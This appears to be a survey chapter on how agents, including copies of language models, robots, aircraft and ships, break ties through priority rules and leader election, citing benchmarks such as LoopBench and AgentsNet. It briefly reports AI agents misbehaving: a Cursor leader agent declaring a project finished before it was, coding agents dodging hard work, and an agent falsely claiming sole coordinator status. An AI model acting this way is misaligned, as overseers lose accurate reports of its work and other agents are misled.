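Unlike the coin-tossing studies, which told models to be random, *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would discover for themselves that they should wait or vary their behaviour. It placed 3, 5 or 11 copies of a model in a ring, where each agent chose one of two colours and tried to differ from both neighbours. Because the number of agents was always odd, the best possible outcome was one clashing pair.

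If all the agents in the ring start with the same colour and each switches to avoid its neighbours, they all switch together and clash again, a pattern called livelock. The agents could see their own and their neighbours' past colours and keep private notes between steps, but they couldn't send messages. Each run lasted 15 steps, and Parsaee and colleagues repeated each setting five times. A score of 100 means the ring had only one clash throughout, and 0 means it stayed as bad as at the start.

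| Agent | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI reasoning model) | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Reconsiders with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Reconsiders only if clashing | 67.5 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| Conservative random | 67.5 | 72.5 | 62.3 |
| Random | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |

A simple program that reconsiders its colour with probability 0.3 beat o3 on every ring. If two clashing neighbours follow this rule, exactly one reconsiders in 42% of steps (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). o3 was hardly better than random colouring on the ring of three, but clearly better on the ring of 11.

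o3's advantage was that it stopped when things were going well. Its moves increased the number of clashes in at most about 1% of steps, compared with 7% to 12% for the two programs that reconsider. But this measure can mislead. GPT-4.1 Nano did just as well on it in the ring of three, because the number of clashes can't increase when everyone already clashes.

The notes show that o3's agents escaped the loop by adding to their initial plan of avoiding their neighbours' colours. They later adopted rules such as waiting one turn before switching. Waiting breaks the loop only if some agents wait while others switch. In one run with five agents, three held their colours while the other two kept flipping, which let the ring settle. If all five had adopted the same waiting rule at once, they would have kept flipping together, only more slowly. The copies could behave differently because their text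 was randomly sampled and each prompt contained a different node number.

GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and o3-mini failed to break out of the loop. But when Parsaee and colleagues gave o3-mini the notes from a successful o3 run, it escaped in two of three trials on the ring of three, so it could apply a strategy it hadn't found itself. They also ran a few trials on that ring with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. All three reached the best outcome, although Gemini didn't always stay there. GPT-5.1 did it without relying on chance. One of its agents wrote that when everyone keeps clashing, the agent with the smallest node number should switch and the others should stay.

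## When do priority rules settle who goes first?

The GPT-5.1 agent that wanted the smallest node number to switch had proposed a priority rule. Such a rule needs neither luck nor messages, and it can break a tie at once, but only under four conditions:

1. All the agents observe the ranking feature alike.
2. No two agents tie.
3. The ranking contains no cycle, such as A before B, B before C and C before A.
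4. The agents comply. The lower-ranked one has to wait, and the higher-ranked one has to go.

### How each condition fails

"First to arrive goes first" works only if both cars agree about who arrived first. Suppose each car estimates the time between the two arrivals with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 seconds. Cars that arrive 0.3 seconds apart then disagree about the order in about 0.3% of encounters. They disagree in 27% of encounters when they arrive 0.1 seconds apart, and in 50% when they arrive at the same time. Half of the disagreements make both cars go and half make both wait, so when the cars arrive at the same time, the rule works no better than having each car toss a coin.

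For near ties, many traffic codes require each driver to yield to the car on the right. If three cars reach a crossing together from three of its four roads, one has an empty road on its right and can go first. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right. The car from the south waits for the one from the east, east waits for north, north for west and west for south, so nobody moves. The rule also doesn't help two cars that meet head-on at a gap, because neither is on the other's right.

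Urgency would often be the fairest basis for a ranking. In their 2025 survey, Chandra and colleagues give the example of an ambulance robot and a delivery robot that reach a crossing together. Either order is safe, but the ambulance should go first. However, urgency is private, so robots usually have to infer each other's. If they could announce it, a company would gain by having its robots claim an emergency every time. An auction can discourage this by making robots pay to go first, but it needs an auctioneer that all the companies trust and a way to collect the money.

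An agent can fail to follow a priority rule without cheating. If the top-ranked robot breaks down, a strict order leaves every robot behind it waiting. The warehouse controller designed by Rostomyan and colleagues replaces the strict order with preferences, so no robot has a fixed place in the queue. In their simulations, when one robot failed, the others kept coordinating.

### Ranking resources instead of agents

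A designer can also rank the things that agents compete for. Give every resource a different number, and let an agent request only resources with higher numbers than any it already holds. No circular wait can then form, for the following reason:

1. Suppose that *n* agents do form a circle. Agent 1 waits for a resource that agent 2 holds, agent 2 waits for one that agent 3 holds, and so on, until agent *n* waits for one that agent 1 holds.
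2. Let *r*₁ be the number of the resource that agent 1 is waiting for, *r*₂ the number of the one that agent 2 is waiting for, and so on.
3. Agent 2 holds *r*₁ and is requesting *r*₂, so *r*₂ must be higher than *r*₁. By the same argument, *r*₃ is higher than *r*₂, and the numbers keep rising up to *r*ₙ.
4. Agent 1 holds *r*ₙ and is requesting *r*₁, so *r*₁ must be higher than *r*ₙ. That would make *r*₁ higher than itself, which is impossible.

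If the forks at the philosophers' table are numbered from 1 to 5 and everyone picks up the lower-numbered fork first, four philosophers reach to the same side and the one between forks 5 and 1 reaches to the other. They therefore can't all hold one fork while waiting for a neighbor's. The ordering prompt in DPBench served the same purpose using seat numbers.

The proof applies to both copies and differently built agents because it assumes nothing about how they choose, but the agents must share the numbering. Suppose two coding agents lock files in alphabetical order, but one sorts capital letters before small ones and the other ignores case. The first locks "Test" before "main" and the second locks "main" before "Test", so each can end up holding the file the other needs.

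Numbering resources also works only if something grants each resource to one agent at a time. A file system does this, but nothing on a street does when two cars are waiting to enter the same gap. The cars are competing for a single resource, so numbering can't determine which one gets it.

### Aircraft that choose the same manoeuvre

The aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) handles a splitting task in which a mistake can kill hundreds of people. When two aircraft are about to pass too close, it advises each crew to climb, descend or limit its vertical speed, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. If both climb or both descend, they may collide. The two systems coordinate by radio:

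1. Each system projects the other aircraft's path and works out whether going up or down would give more separation.
2. Before choosing, it checks whether the other aircraft has already sent its choice. If so, it normally takes the opposite direction.
3. It sends its own choice once a second, in the form of a restriction. An aircraft that has chosen up limits the other to down.
4. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher Mode S address reverses its choice. This address is a number that identifies the aircraft's transponder.

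The two systems usually detect the threat at slightly different times, so step 2 settles most encounters. The address is used only when step 2 doesn't, and it works well because each system has both addresses and they are never equal. The address has nothing to do with which aircraft ought to climb, but that doesn't matter as long as they go in different directions.

The main weakness of priority rules is that one side may not follow them. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, describes two aircraft converging at the same altitude because an air traffic controller's instruction leads one crew to move against the advisory from its collision avoidance system (TCAS). MITRE knew of 12 incidents in a category that covers both this scenario and encounters where only one aircraft receives advisories. The worst known case was over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. A controller told an airliner to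 descend while its TCAS was advising a climb, the other aircraft followed its own advisory to descend, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The fixed ranking made this harder to repair. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) found that an earlier proposal for reversing advisories could help in only half of the cases where both aircraft had TCAS, because the aircraft with the lower address controls the choice of direction. Presumably the proposal failed whenever that aircraft was the one not following its advisory. The briefing *TCAS II version 7.1* explains that this version checks whether each aircraft is following its advisory and, if one isn't, reverses the advisory of the aircraft that is.

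TCAS is good evidence that priority rules can work between differently built machines, since several manufacturers make the equipment. But they all build it to one published standard, so it is also a clear case of a shared protocol. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, introduces a newer family of systems, ACAS X, which must also remain fully interoperable with TCAS 7.1.

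### Ships that meet head-on or crossing

Ships coordinate with much less communication. Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, two power-driven ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. The rule makes this a matching task with a known answer, so neither ship needs to outrank the other. When two power-driven ships cross, the ship with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed. Crossing is a splitting task in which the ships' positions determine their roles.

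The head-on and crossing rules normally keep ships safe even when two crews disagree about which one applies. A crew that doubts whether a meeting is head-on must assume that it is and turn to starboard. If the other crew thinks the ships are crossing, it will either hold its course or give way, usually by turning to starboard as well. At a road junction, by contrast, a disagreement about whether two cars arrived at the same time can lead both drivers to go.

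The regulations also cover ships that fail to give way. The ship with the right of way may act once it is clear that the other isn't giving way, and it must act when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. If possible, it shouldn't turn to port for a ship on its port side, because the other ship may be making a late turn to starboard, and the two would then turn towards each other.

The crossing rule can still produce a cycle. If three ships converge on one point from evenly spaced directions, each has to give way to one ship and hold its course for another. This is less serious than the cycle at the crossroads, because in open water all three can turn to starboard and circle past one another.

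Ships from every country use these collision rules, so they provide evidence about encounters between strangers, unlike most evidence on standoffs. But the rules were written for human crews, who have to judge when there is a risk of collision and when another ship is failing to act. Developers of autonomous ships have to turn those judgements into numerical thresholds, and two developers may choose different ones.

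### Robots that push each other aside

In a crowded warehouse, deciding who goes first isn't enough, because the robot that has to yield may have nowhere to go. Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), which Okumura and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with this on a grid where each cell holds one robot. It plans one step at a time:

1. The robots choose in order of priority. The top robot, Y, reserves the neighbouring cell that is closest to its goal.
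2. If a lower-ranked robot, X, is in that cell, X inherits Y's priority for this step and must find another cell.
3. If X needs a cell that a third robot occupies, that robot inherits the priority too, and the chain continues.
4. If the last robot in the chain finds a free cell, the whole chain moves. If it finds none, the robot before it tries a different cell, and Y may have to choose again.

The inheritance in step 2 matters when a third robot, M, ranks below Y but above X and wants the only cell X could move to. Without inheritance, M would take that cell, and Y would be stuck behind X despite outranking both. With inheritance, X chooses before M.

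PIBT's guarantee depends on the map. According to *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020), the highest-priority robot can always move to any neighbouring cell if the map is suitable, for example if it stays connected when any single cell is removed. A map with a dead end fails this test, because a robot at the far end can't get past one coming in. A robot's priority rises at every step until it reaches its goal, and then drops. On a suitable map, every robot therefore eventually gets top priority and reaches its goal, as *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) explains. PIBT doesn't guarantee that all the robots will be at their goals at the same time, since a robot that has arrived may have to move aside for others. This suits a warehouse, where new jobs keep coming in.

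PIBT also assumes that a robot can leave its cell in the next step, but many warehouse robots have to turn on the spot first. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that a robot can therefore reserve a cell that its occupant won't have left in time. *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) avoids this problem by planning combinations of turns, moves and waits. Combined with traffic guidance and a method that repairs parts of the plan, this version beat the best earlier methods when tasks arrived continuously and planning time was limited.

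Planning one step at a time keeps PIBT fast but short-sighted. *GuardPIBT* (2026) notes that choosing cells from local information may not be enough in dense traffic or long jams. *Planning over MAPF Agent Dependencies via Multi-Dependency PIBT* (2026) has robots plan several steps ahead. It also compares ways of ranking them, because earlier work found that the ranking affects how well PIBT clears deadlocks.

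All these results come from robots controlled by one planning method. A robot from another company wouldn't inherit another robot's priority or move on request, so the planner would have to treat it as an obstacle.

### Changing speed at a doorway

Robots that don't communicate can still create a ranking by how they move. In their 2023 method for doorways, Chandra and colleagues do this by changing the robots' speeds, and they calculate how large the speed difference must be for one robot to get through before the other arrives.

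Suppose both robots have length *l* and are at distance *d* from the point where their paths meet. One is travelling at speed *v* and the other slightly slower, at *v* − *ε*. The faster robot multiplies its speed by *ζ*. It has to cover *d* + *l* to clear the point completely, which takes (*d* + *l*)/(*ζv*). The slower one arrives after *d*/(*v* − *ε*). The faster robot is clear in time if

*ζ* ≥ (1 + *l*/*d*)(1 − *ε*/*v*).

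If the robots are one length away from the point and their speeds are almost equal, *ζ* has to be at least 2. In general, the faster robot must travel at least 1 + *l*/*d* times as fast as the other, where *l* is a robot's length and *d* is its distance from the point. The required ratio is 1.25 at four lengths away and 3 at half a length. The method uses a ratio of 2, which leaves a margin if the robots react more than one length away but is too low if they react any closer.

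The faster robot speeds up and the slower one slows down, because this is the smallest change that produces the required ratio. If both are moving at about 1 metre per second, the new speeds are about 1.2 and 0.6. The priority rule is therefore "faster goes first". It has the usual weakness that when the speeds are nearly equal, small errors may lead each robot to measure itself as the faster one. Chandra and colleagues leave sensor errors to future work. A central auction settles exact ties, and the highest bidder goes first.

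In tests with two small model cars at a doorway, only the three of five speed combinations that satisfied the ratio of 2 succeeded. The ratio also held for a wheeled robot paired with a legged one. In simulated doorways, crossings and hallways, the full method had no collisions or deadlocks, while three methods without any way to break symmetry always deadlocked. Nearly all the other methods that could break symmetry also avoided deadlock, so the full method's main benefit over them was smoother movement. At the doorway, its robots strayed 0.09 metres from their preferred paths on average, compared with 1.87 metres for a method that nudges them at random. The two simulated robots took almost equally long to reach their goals, which is puzzling because the method holds one of them back.

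In most of these tests, the robots all used the same method, even when their bodies differed. People can't be expected to follow it, so with them the robot makes the whole adjustment itself, roughly halving or doubling its speed if the two start out equal. In demonstrations, a robot slowed down behind a person at a doorway and sped up when a person hesitated at a crossing. The same approach might work with another company's robot, but only if the two robots don't both speed up or both slow down.

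Later work shows how a ranking can slip in unnoticed. *LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) applied the same ratio to robots that sense their surroundings as a cloud of points. Two simulated robots succeeded in all 50 runs at a doorway and all 50 at a crossing, while every run without the speed changes ended in a collision. However, the program always updates Robot 1 before Robot 2, and Robot 2 slows down. The two started from rest at equal distances, so the update order probably broke the tie, and real robots from different companies have no such order.

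Sinhmar and colleagues' controller magnifies small differences in arrival time and uses no fixed ratio. Each robot weighs a conflict against any others it faces, so two robots can respond to the same encounter with different strength. The controller's guarantees hold even when robots have different bodies and limited sensing errors, as long as every robot runs it.

For differently built robots, safety is easier to guarantee than progress. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a safety filter for robots with different abilities and reports simulations with up to 30 robots. The filter doesn't guarantee that the robots will avoid deadlock.

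### Starvation and priority that rises with time

A fixed ranking can prevent every deadlock and still leave one agent waiting indefinitely, which computer scientists call starvation. Suppose ten robots outrank yours at a doorway, and each independently needs it in 30% of time slots. The doorway is free for your robot in 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of slots, so it waits 35 slots on average. If the higher-ranked robots always need the doorway, your robot never gets through.

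Starvation matters less for aircraft, because the same two rarely meet and the one that reverses its choice loses little. But robotaxis from the same two companies may meet every day. If lower number plates always went first, a company with high plates would lose nearly every encounter and have a reason to stop complying. In a 2025 survey, Chandra and colleagues raise a similar concern about the right-hand rule for robots. They note that it clears deadlocks but can be unfair and can force a fast robot to slow down suddenly.

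The standard remedy is ageing, which raises an agent's priority as it waits:

priority = *b* + *a* × (time waited),

where *b* is the agent's starting rank and *a* sets how fast its priority rises. Suppose an urgent robot starts at 60, an ordinary one starts at 0, and both gain 2 points a second. An urgent robot goes ahead of an ordinary one that arrived less than 30 seconds earlier, but never ahead of one that has waited longer. The rule amounts to order of arrival with a 30-second head start for urgent robots. Nobody can starve as long as each robot takes a limited time and only so many can arrive within 30 seconds. PIBT's rising priorities follow the same idea.

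Ageing is harder between strangers, since a car that has just turned into a street can't see how long the other has been waiting. A rule based on a public clock would avoid this problem. For example, the car with the lower number plate could go first on even dates and the one with the higher plate on odd dates. This would share the waiting more evenly without anyone keeping count, but all the companies would still have to adopt the rule.

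### Which rules can a stranger know?

| Rule | Ranking feature | Where a stranger can learn it | Where it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to the right | Position at a junction | Traffic law | Four cars at once, or two head-on |
| Downhill vehicle gives way | Slope | Traffic law in some places | Level streets |
| Ships' crossing rule | Position of the other ship | International regulations | Three ships in a cycle |
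| TCAS reversal | Mode S address | Published technical standard | Aircraft without the equipment |
| Faster robot goes first | Speed | Research papers, or perhaps by watching | Equal speeds |
| PIBT | Priority stored in the planner | Nowhere, unless the operator shares it | Robots outside the fleet |

Public law is the best starting point for cars from different companies, and it sometimes covers narrow streets. California's vehicle code, for example, requires the vehicle going downhill to give way where two can't pass, and to back up if necessary. Two companies can implement that rule without coordinating, provided both cars identify the same one as going downhill.

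But public rules often leave details for each company to decide privately. US traffic codes commonly tell drivers to yield to the vehicle on the right when two vehicles reach a junction at about the same time, and each company has to decide what "about" means. Suppose one company treats arrivals within 0.2 seconds as a tie and another uses 0.5 seconds. The first company's car arrives from the left, 0.4 seconds before the second company's car arrives from the right. The first car doesn't count this as a tie, so it goes first because it arrived first. The second car does count it as a tie, so it goes first because it is on the right. Both cars enter the junction, even though they measured the arrivals perfectly and followed the same law.

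## Can agents elect a leader when no procedure is agreed?

Electing a leader takes only one successful tie-break, because the leader can then settle every later question for the group. A priority rule has to work at every encounter, so two companies that interpret it differently can clash repeatedly. Suppose two robots share a building and block each other 50 times a day. Tossing coins to settle each standoff would take an average of 100 rounds a day, while tossing coins to choose a leader would take an average of two rounds in total.

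Electing a leader helps more when a group has to divide up several roles. If five agents each pick one of five tasks at random, they all pick different tasks in 3.84% of rounds, so they need about 26 rounds on average. If each instead volunteers to lead with probability 1/5, exactly one volunteers in 41% of rounds. The group then has a leader after 2.4 rounds on average, and the leader can assign the tasks. But two cars that meet once gain nothing from an election, because choosing a leader is the same problem as choosing who goes first.

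Procedures built around a leader make critical decisions easy but are often slow, because little of the work happens in parallel, according to lecture notes hosted by the University of Freiburg.

### An election among nameless agents

Identical agents acting in step can't elect a leader deterministically, so Itai and Rodeh gave each agent its own source of random numbers. In a widely taught version of their algorithm, the agents form a ring and pass messages in one direction. Each agent draws a number and sends it to the next, with a counter that goes up by one each time the message is passed on.

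1. An agent that receives a number higher than its own drops out. From then on, it only passes messages along.
2. An agent still in the race discards any lower number it receives.
3. In a ring of *n* agents, a message whose counter has reached *n* is back with its sender. If nobody else drew the same number, the sender is the leader and tells the others.
4. If several agents share the highest number, they draw again and the rest stay out.

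Suppose three agents draw 7, 2 and 7. The agent with the 2 drops out. Each of the others receives a 7 that has travelled only one or two steps, so it must have come from another agent, and they both draw again.

Two agents that draw from *K* numbers tie with probability 1/*K*, which is 50% for two numbers and 0.1% for 1,000. With five agents and 1,000 numbers, two or more share the highest number about 0.25% of the time, so one round is nearly always enough. Language models would lose much of the benefit of a larger range if they made up the numbers themselves. If a model answers 42 in 30% of its draws, two copies both answer 42 in 9% of elections, however large the range.

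Itai and Rodeh also analyse a version in which each remaining candidate volunteers with probability 1/*a*, where *a* is the number of remaining candidates. Each volunteer sends a one-bit message around the ring, and every agent counts the messages. If there is one, its sender becomes the leader. If there are several, only the volunteers remain candidates, and if there are none, the same candidates try again. In a large ring this takes 2.44 attempts on average, compared with 2.72 if all the agents became candidates again after each failed attempt.

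A variant needs only 1.58 attempts because the agents also record when each pebble passes. If two pebbles are unevenly spaced around the ring, the agents can use the spacing to tell the senders apart and don't have to draw again.

### If the agents don't know how many they are

All these versions assume that the agents know the size of the ring. If they don't, an agent that drew a 7 and receives a 7 can't tell whether its own message has come back or another agent drew the same number.

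Itai and Rodeh proved that if nameless agents have no information about the size of their ring, no procedure that is sure to stop can give them a guaranteed chance of working it out correctly. If a procedure gives the right answer in a ring of three, then in a ring of several million, some long stretch of agents will by chance draw the same numbers as three agents passing messages round and round, and will conclude that they are in a ring of three. *Non-Uniform Content-Oblivious Leader* (2025) concludes that agents who can't learn the size of their ring can't elect a leader and be sure they have finished, because having a leader would let them measure the ring.

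Itai and Rodeh's agents can elect a leader without error even if they know only that their number is at least *N* and less than 2*N*. A range of 10 to 19 is therefore narrow enough, but 10 to 20 is too wide, because a ring of 20 can look to its members like a ring of 10. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007) explains that any upper limit on their number is enough if the agents can tolerate a small risk of error.

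Two cars at a gap can see that there are only two of them, so this limit seldom affects them. It matters more in a larger jam, where a robotaxi stopped at the kerb may be stuck like the others or just waiting for a passenger. Software agents on an open network may not know how many others want the same resource.

### What every election presupposes

Itai and Rodeh's proofs concern copies, since every agent in the ring runs the same program. Agents from different developers would also need to share four things:

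1. A channel. If one car sends radio messages and the other has only cameras, no votes or numbers get through.
2. A message format. Each agent has to recognise which part of a message is the number and which election it belongs to.
3. A comparison rule, such as "the highest number wins".
4. A way to notice that the leader has died. Leaders commonly send a regular signal, and the others hold a new election when it stops. But the signal also stops if the connection breaks, and the agents that lose contact may then elect a second leader while the first is still working. If one developer allows two seconds of silence and another allows ten, their agents can disagree about whether there is a leader at all.

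A mismatch in the comparison rule is worse than having no rule. Suppose car A uses the rule that the higher number wins, and car B uses the rule that the lower number wins. If A draws 7 and B draws 3, each wins by its own rule, and if the draws are reversed, each loses. The election fails every time unless they tie and draw again. Two cars that tossed coins instead would have passed in half of their attempts.

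The developers could avoid this by choosing the same procedure, but that is also a coordination problem. If ten procedures are equally good and two developers each pick one at random, they match 10% of the time. They could use another procedure to make the choice, but they would have to agree on that one too.

Still, the agents are better off, because they now face a matching task instead of a splitting task. Reasoning alike helps them match, and "highest wins" is probably more of a focal point than "lowest wins". In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, different language models that had to name the same thing succeeded 53% of the time.

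Agents that can talk could also propose a procedure. If both propose at once, they need a rule for choosing between the proposals. They can usually avoid proposing at once by waiting a random time before they speak, as long as each accepts the first proposal it hears. That habit is much easier to share than a complete election protocol.

### How far does natural language help?

Agents that communicate in natural language need no special message format and can explain a comparison rule to one another. The largest test is *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which connected 4, 8 or 16 copies of a language model in a network where each agent could write only to its neighbours. The agents exchanged enough rounds of messages for information to cross the whole network. Each then answered whether it was the leader, and the group succeeded if exactly one said yes.

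The table compares this task with a matching task, in which every agent had to choose the same value (0 or 1), and a splitting task, in which neighbours had to join different groups.

| Model | One leader | Same value | Neighbours in different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 98% | 99% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | 58% |
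| o4-mini | 92% | 92% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 99% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 99% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 85% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 85% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 67% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 69% | 14% |

If *n* agents sent no messages and each said yes with probability 1/*n*, they would elect exactly one leader about 40% of the time, averaged over the three group sizes. Llama 4 Scout did about as well as this baseline, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did much worse.

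The high scores of the better models are weak evidence of how well independently trained agents would do. The agents all ran the same model, had unique first names, knew the size of the group and the number of rounds, and followed the same message format. Unique names let a group elect a leader without randomness, using a priority rule such as "the alphabetically first name wins", so the only difficulty is agreeing on the rule. The test is also slightly easier than a full election, because the other agents don't have to know who the leader is.

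Success fell as the networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, and with 100 agents it almost never succeeded at any of the tasks. One likely reason is that an election fails if even one agent wrongly answers "yes". If each agent independently gets its answer right 99% of the time, a group of 16 succeeds in 85% of elections and a group of 100 in 37%.

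The transcripts show that agents can exchange messages and still fail to coordinate. In one splitting task, an o4-mini agent named Henry told its neighbours only that its priority was 42 and asked for theirs. Another agent, Kyle, worked out that Henry wanted to rank them and picked 7. But two agents both picked 17, one didn't take part, and the group never agreed on how to compare the numbers or use the ranking. Some agents chose groups by guessing what their neighbours would do, and others announced one group and then joined another.

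In another run, several Gemini 2.5 Pro agents had proposed Group 2. They reacted to the clash at the same moment, and five or more of them moved to Group 3 together. Two of them, Samuel and Tyler, correctly identified crossed messages as the cause. This is a livelock, and it resembles the DPBench result that copies of Gemini gained nothing from a single round of messages.

Some groups also agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, each agent assumed a strategy without mentioning it. Unspoken assumptions might well cause more trouble between agents from different developers, since copies of the same agent tend to assume the same thing.

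### Teams of coding agents

Two accounts from early 2026 describe much larger jobs. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had agents build a web browser. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents began as equals and used a shared file to see what the others were doing and claim a task. A lock let only one agent at a time edit the file.

With 20 agents, the team did only the work of two or three, because most of them were waiting for the lock. If the lock was the only bottleneck, each agent must have held it for a third to a half of the time it needed for a task. Some agents never released the lock, some crashed while holding it, and some edited the file without it.

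Cursor then dropped the lock and instead rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That was more robust, but the agents now avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. This second failure is closer to livelock than deadlock, since the agents were busy for long periods without making progress.

Assigning roles solved most of this. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided whether to continue. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how the first single leader was overloaded by having to plan, assign, review and merge work. It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished before it was. In the final design, a main planner can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. This let several hundred agents work at once, and the system peaked at about 1,000 code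 changes an hour.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler at Anthropic without a leader. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the software that stored the project, accepted the first claim, and the other agent had to choose another task.

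This worked while there were many separate tasks. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, handle a random selection of the kernel's files and left the rest to Claude's compiler, so that each agent hit different bugs. Ordinary code made the random selection, so the agents didn't have to be good at choosing randomly.

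It is unclear why locks worked better for Anthropic than for Cursor. Anthropic's agents had a separate lock for each task, while Cursor's competed for one. In Anthropic's setup, git also enforced the claims even if an agent made a mistake. The models and projects differed too. The number of locks probably explains much of the difference, because a single lock held for a long time would slow down any team.

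A single developer set up each team, choosing the models and writing the instructions and the locking scheme. Cursor appointed its planners, and git settled conflicts between Anthropic's agents. Neither team had to elect a leader, so these accounts are evidence that assigned roles help, but not that agents who are strangers to each other can assign them.

### Robot fleets from different vendors

Open-RMF comes closer to the problem of strangers. It is open-source software for buildings where robots from several vendors share corridors, doors and lifts. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes how it handles a conflict:

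1. Each fleet's manager, the software that directs its robots, reports their planned routes to a shared schedule.
2. The schedule detects that two routes will conflict and notifies the managers concerned.
3. Each manager proposes the route it would prefer, and the others respond with routes that fit around it.
4. A judge picks one set of proposals and tells the managers which routes to follow.

The judge is a program that the system integrator, the firm that connects the fleets, installs in advance. By default, it picks the set with the smallest total delay and gives no robot priority, according to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If waiting for the other would delay robot X by 10 seconds and robot Y by 4 seconds, Y waits.

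A manager that can't plan around another's proposal can reject it, but it has to send back a list of routes it could accept, usually between 10 and 200. If negotiations keep failing, the robots may reach a real deadlock. OSRF expects the next negotiation to succeed almost always, because the robots are then standing still while the managers plan.

That may be too optimistic. In *Deconflict issue (#347)*, one robot had to wait for another that would later have to wait for the first. A developer explained that negotiation may not find a solution in such cases, even when one robot can pull over into a side space. The most reliable fix was to build parallel one-way lanes. A user with ten robots on two-way lanes got similar advice in *High CPU Utilization During Negotiation Phase in Open-RMF*.

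The system also depends on how much control each vendor gives up. Some fleets report their routes but take no instructions, and a shared space can have at most one such fleet. Other fleets can yield to it, but if two of them met, the system couldn't make either one yield. OSRF warns that a fleet with no connection to the system will probably cause deadlocks.

In Open-RMF, robots keep moving when a negotiation fails. A developer explains in *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns* that this was partly a way to win over vendors who feared that the system would limit their robots.

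With Open-RMF, differently built robots can settle standoffs by negotiation, but only after an integrator has connected them all to one protocol and installed the judge. A building's owner can require this. The companies in Austin have no common integrator, and someone would have to give an integrator authority over their cars.

### When the leader fails or cheats

A group that relies on a leader stops making decisions when the leader fails. Open-RMF has this weakness because only its schedule checks all the routes for conflicts. A developer answering cwrx777 in *Highy available open-rmf and adapters (#78)* (2021) called the schedule a critical single point of failure and described a backup program that takes over if it stops. In *Traffic schedule node functionality and its fail over (#91)*, JGUO006 tested this by shutting down the schedule, and the backup kept it updated. After the backup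 takes over, it has no backup until an operator starts one. Fixing the order of succession in advance avoids an election, but agents without a shared protocol would have to agree on that order too.

Self-interest is harder to deal with. In the passing game, going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 1. Over 100 encounters, a leader that always goes first gets 200 and its follower gets 100. The follower still prefers this to a deadlock, which is worth nothing, but each agent would rather be the leader. If a fair draw picks the leader, each agent's expected total is 150, so an agent that can rig the draw gains 50. Rigging a draw for a single encounter would gain it only 0.5, so cheating is more worthwhile when one election settles every encounter.

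An agent can easily cheat at "highest number wins", since nobody can check whether it drew 1,000 at random. If both agents always report 1,000, they tie forever. Open-RMF's default judge has a similar weakness, because a vendor could exaggerate how much each detour would delay its robots.

*Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks* (2018) describes a draw that is harder to rig. Five agents, numbered 0 to 4, each pick a number from 0 to 4, and the remainder when the total is divided by 5 identifies the leader. If they pick 3, 1, 4, 4 and 0, the total is 12, the remainder is 2, and agent 2 leads. If at least one agent picks its number at random, every agent is equally likely to lead, as long as the others choose without knowing that number.

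Each agent must send its own number before passing on anyone else's, so that it can't wait to hear all the other numbers first. An agent whose own number doesn't come back correctly cancels the election. The threat of cancellation deters an agent from cheating only if that agent prefers any leader to none. Agents from one company might still share their numbers privately. The agents also have to agree on which of them is number 0, which makes this procedure even more demanding than Itai and Rodeh's.

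A simpler safeguard is to make leadership less valuable. If the leader has to alternate which car goes first, each car collects 150 over 100 encounters and neither has a reason to cheat, but the cars would have to agree on that rule too.

Language-model agents may be easy to deceive in an election. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accept what their neighbours tell them. In one run, an agent wrongly announced in the last round that it was at the centre of the network and should be the only coordinator. Two of the other three believed it, although they had already agreed on a different plan.

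Loyalty to a model family could also make it harder for agents to elect a leader. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes transcripts of an election among agents labelled Qwen, Gpt and Gemma, after three families of language models. In the ninth round, the agents were still divided between several candidates, and some were asking for votes on the grounds that they belonged to the same family. One Qwen model had been told it was a Gemma, so the experiment could separate the effect of the label from that of the model. The transcripts are only examples, but they suggest that visible identities, which can help agents assign roles, can also divide them into rival groups.

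## Can agents trained apart learn conventions that fit a stranger?

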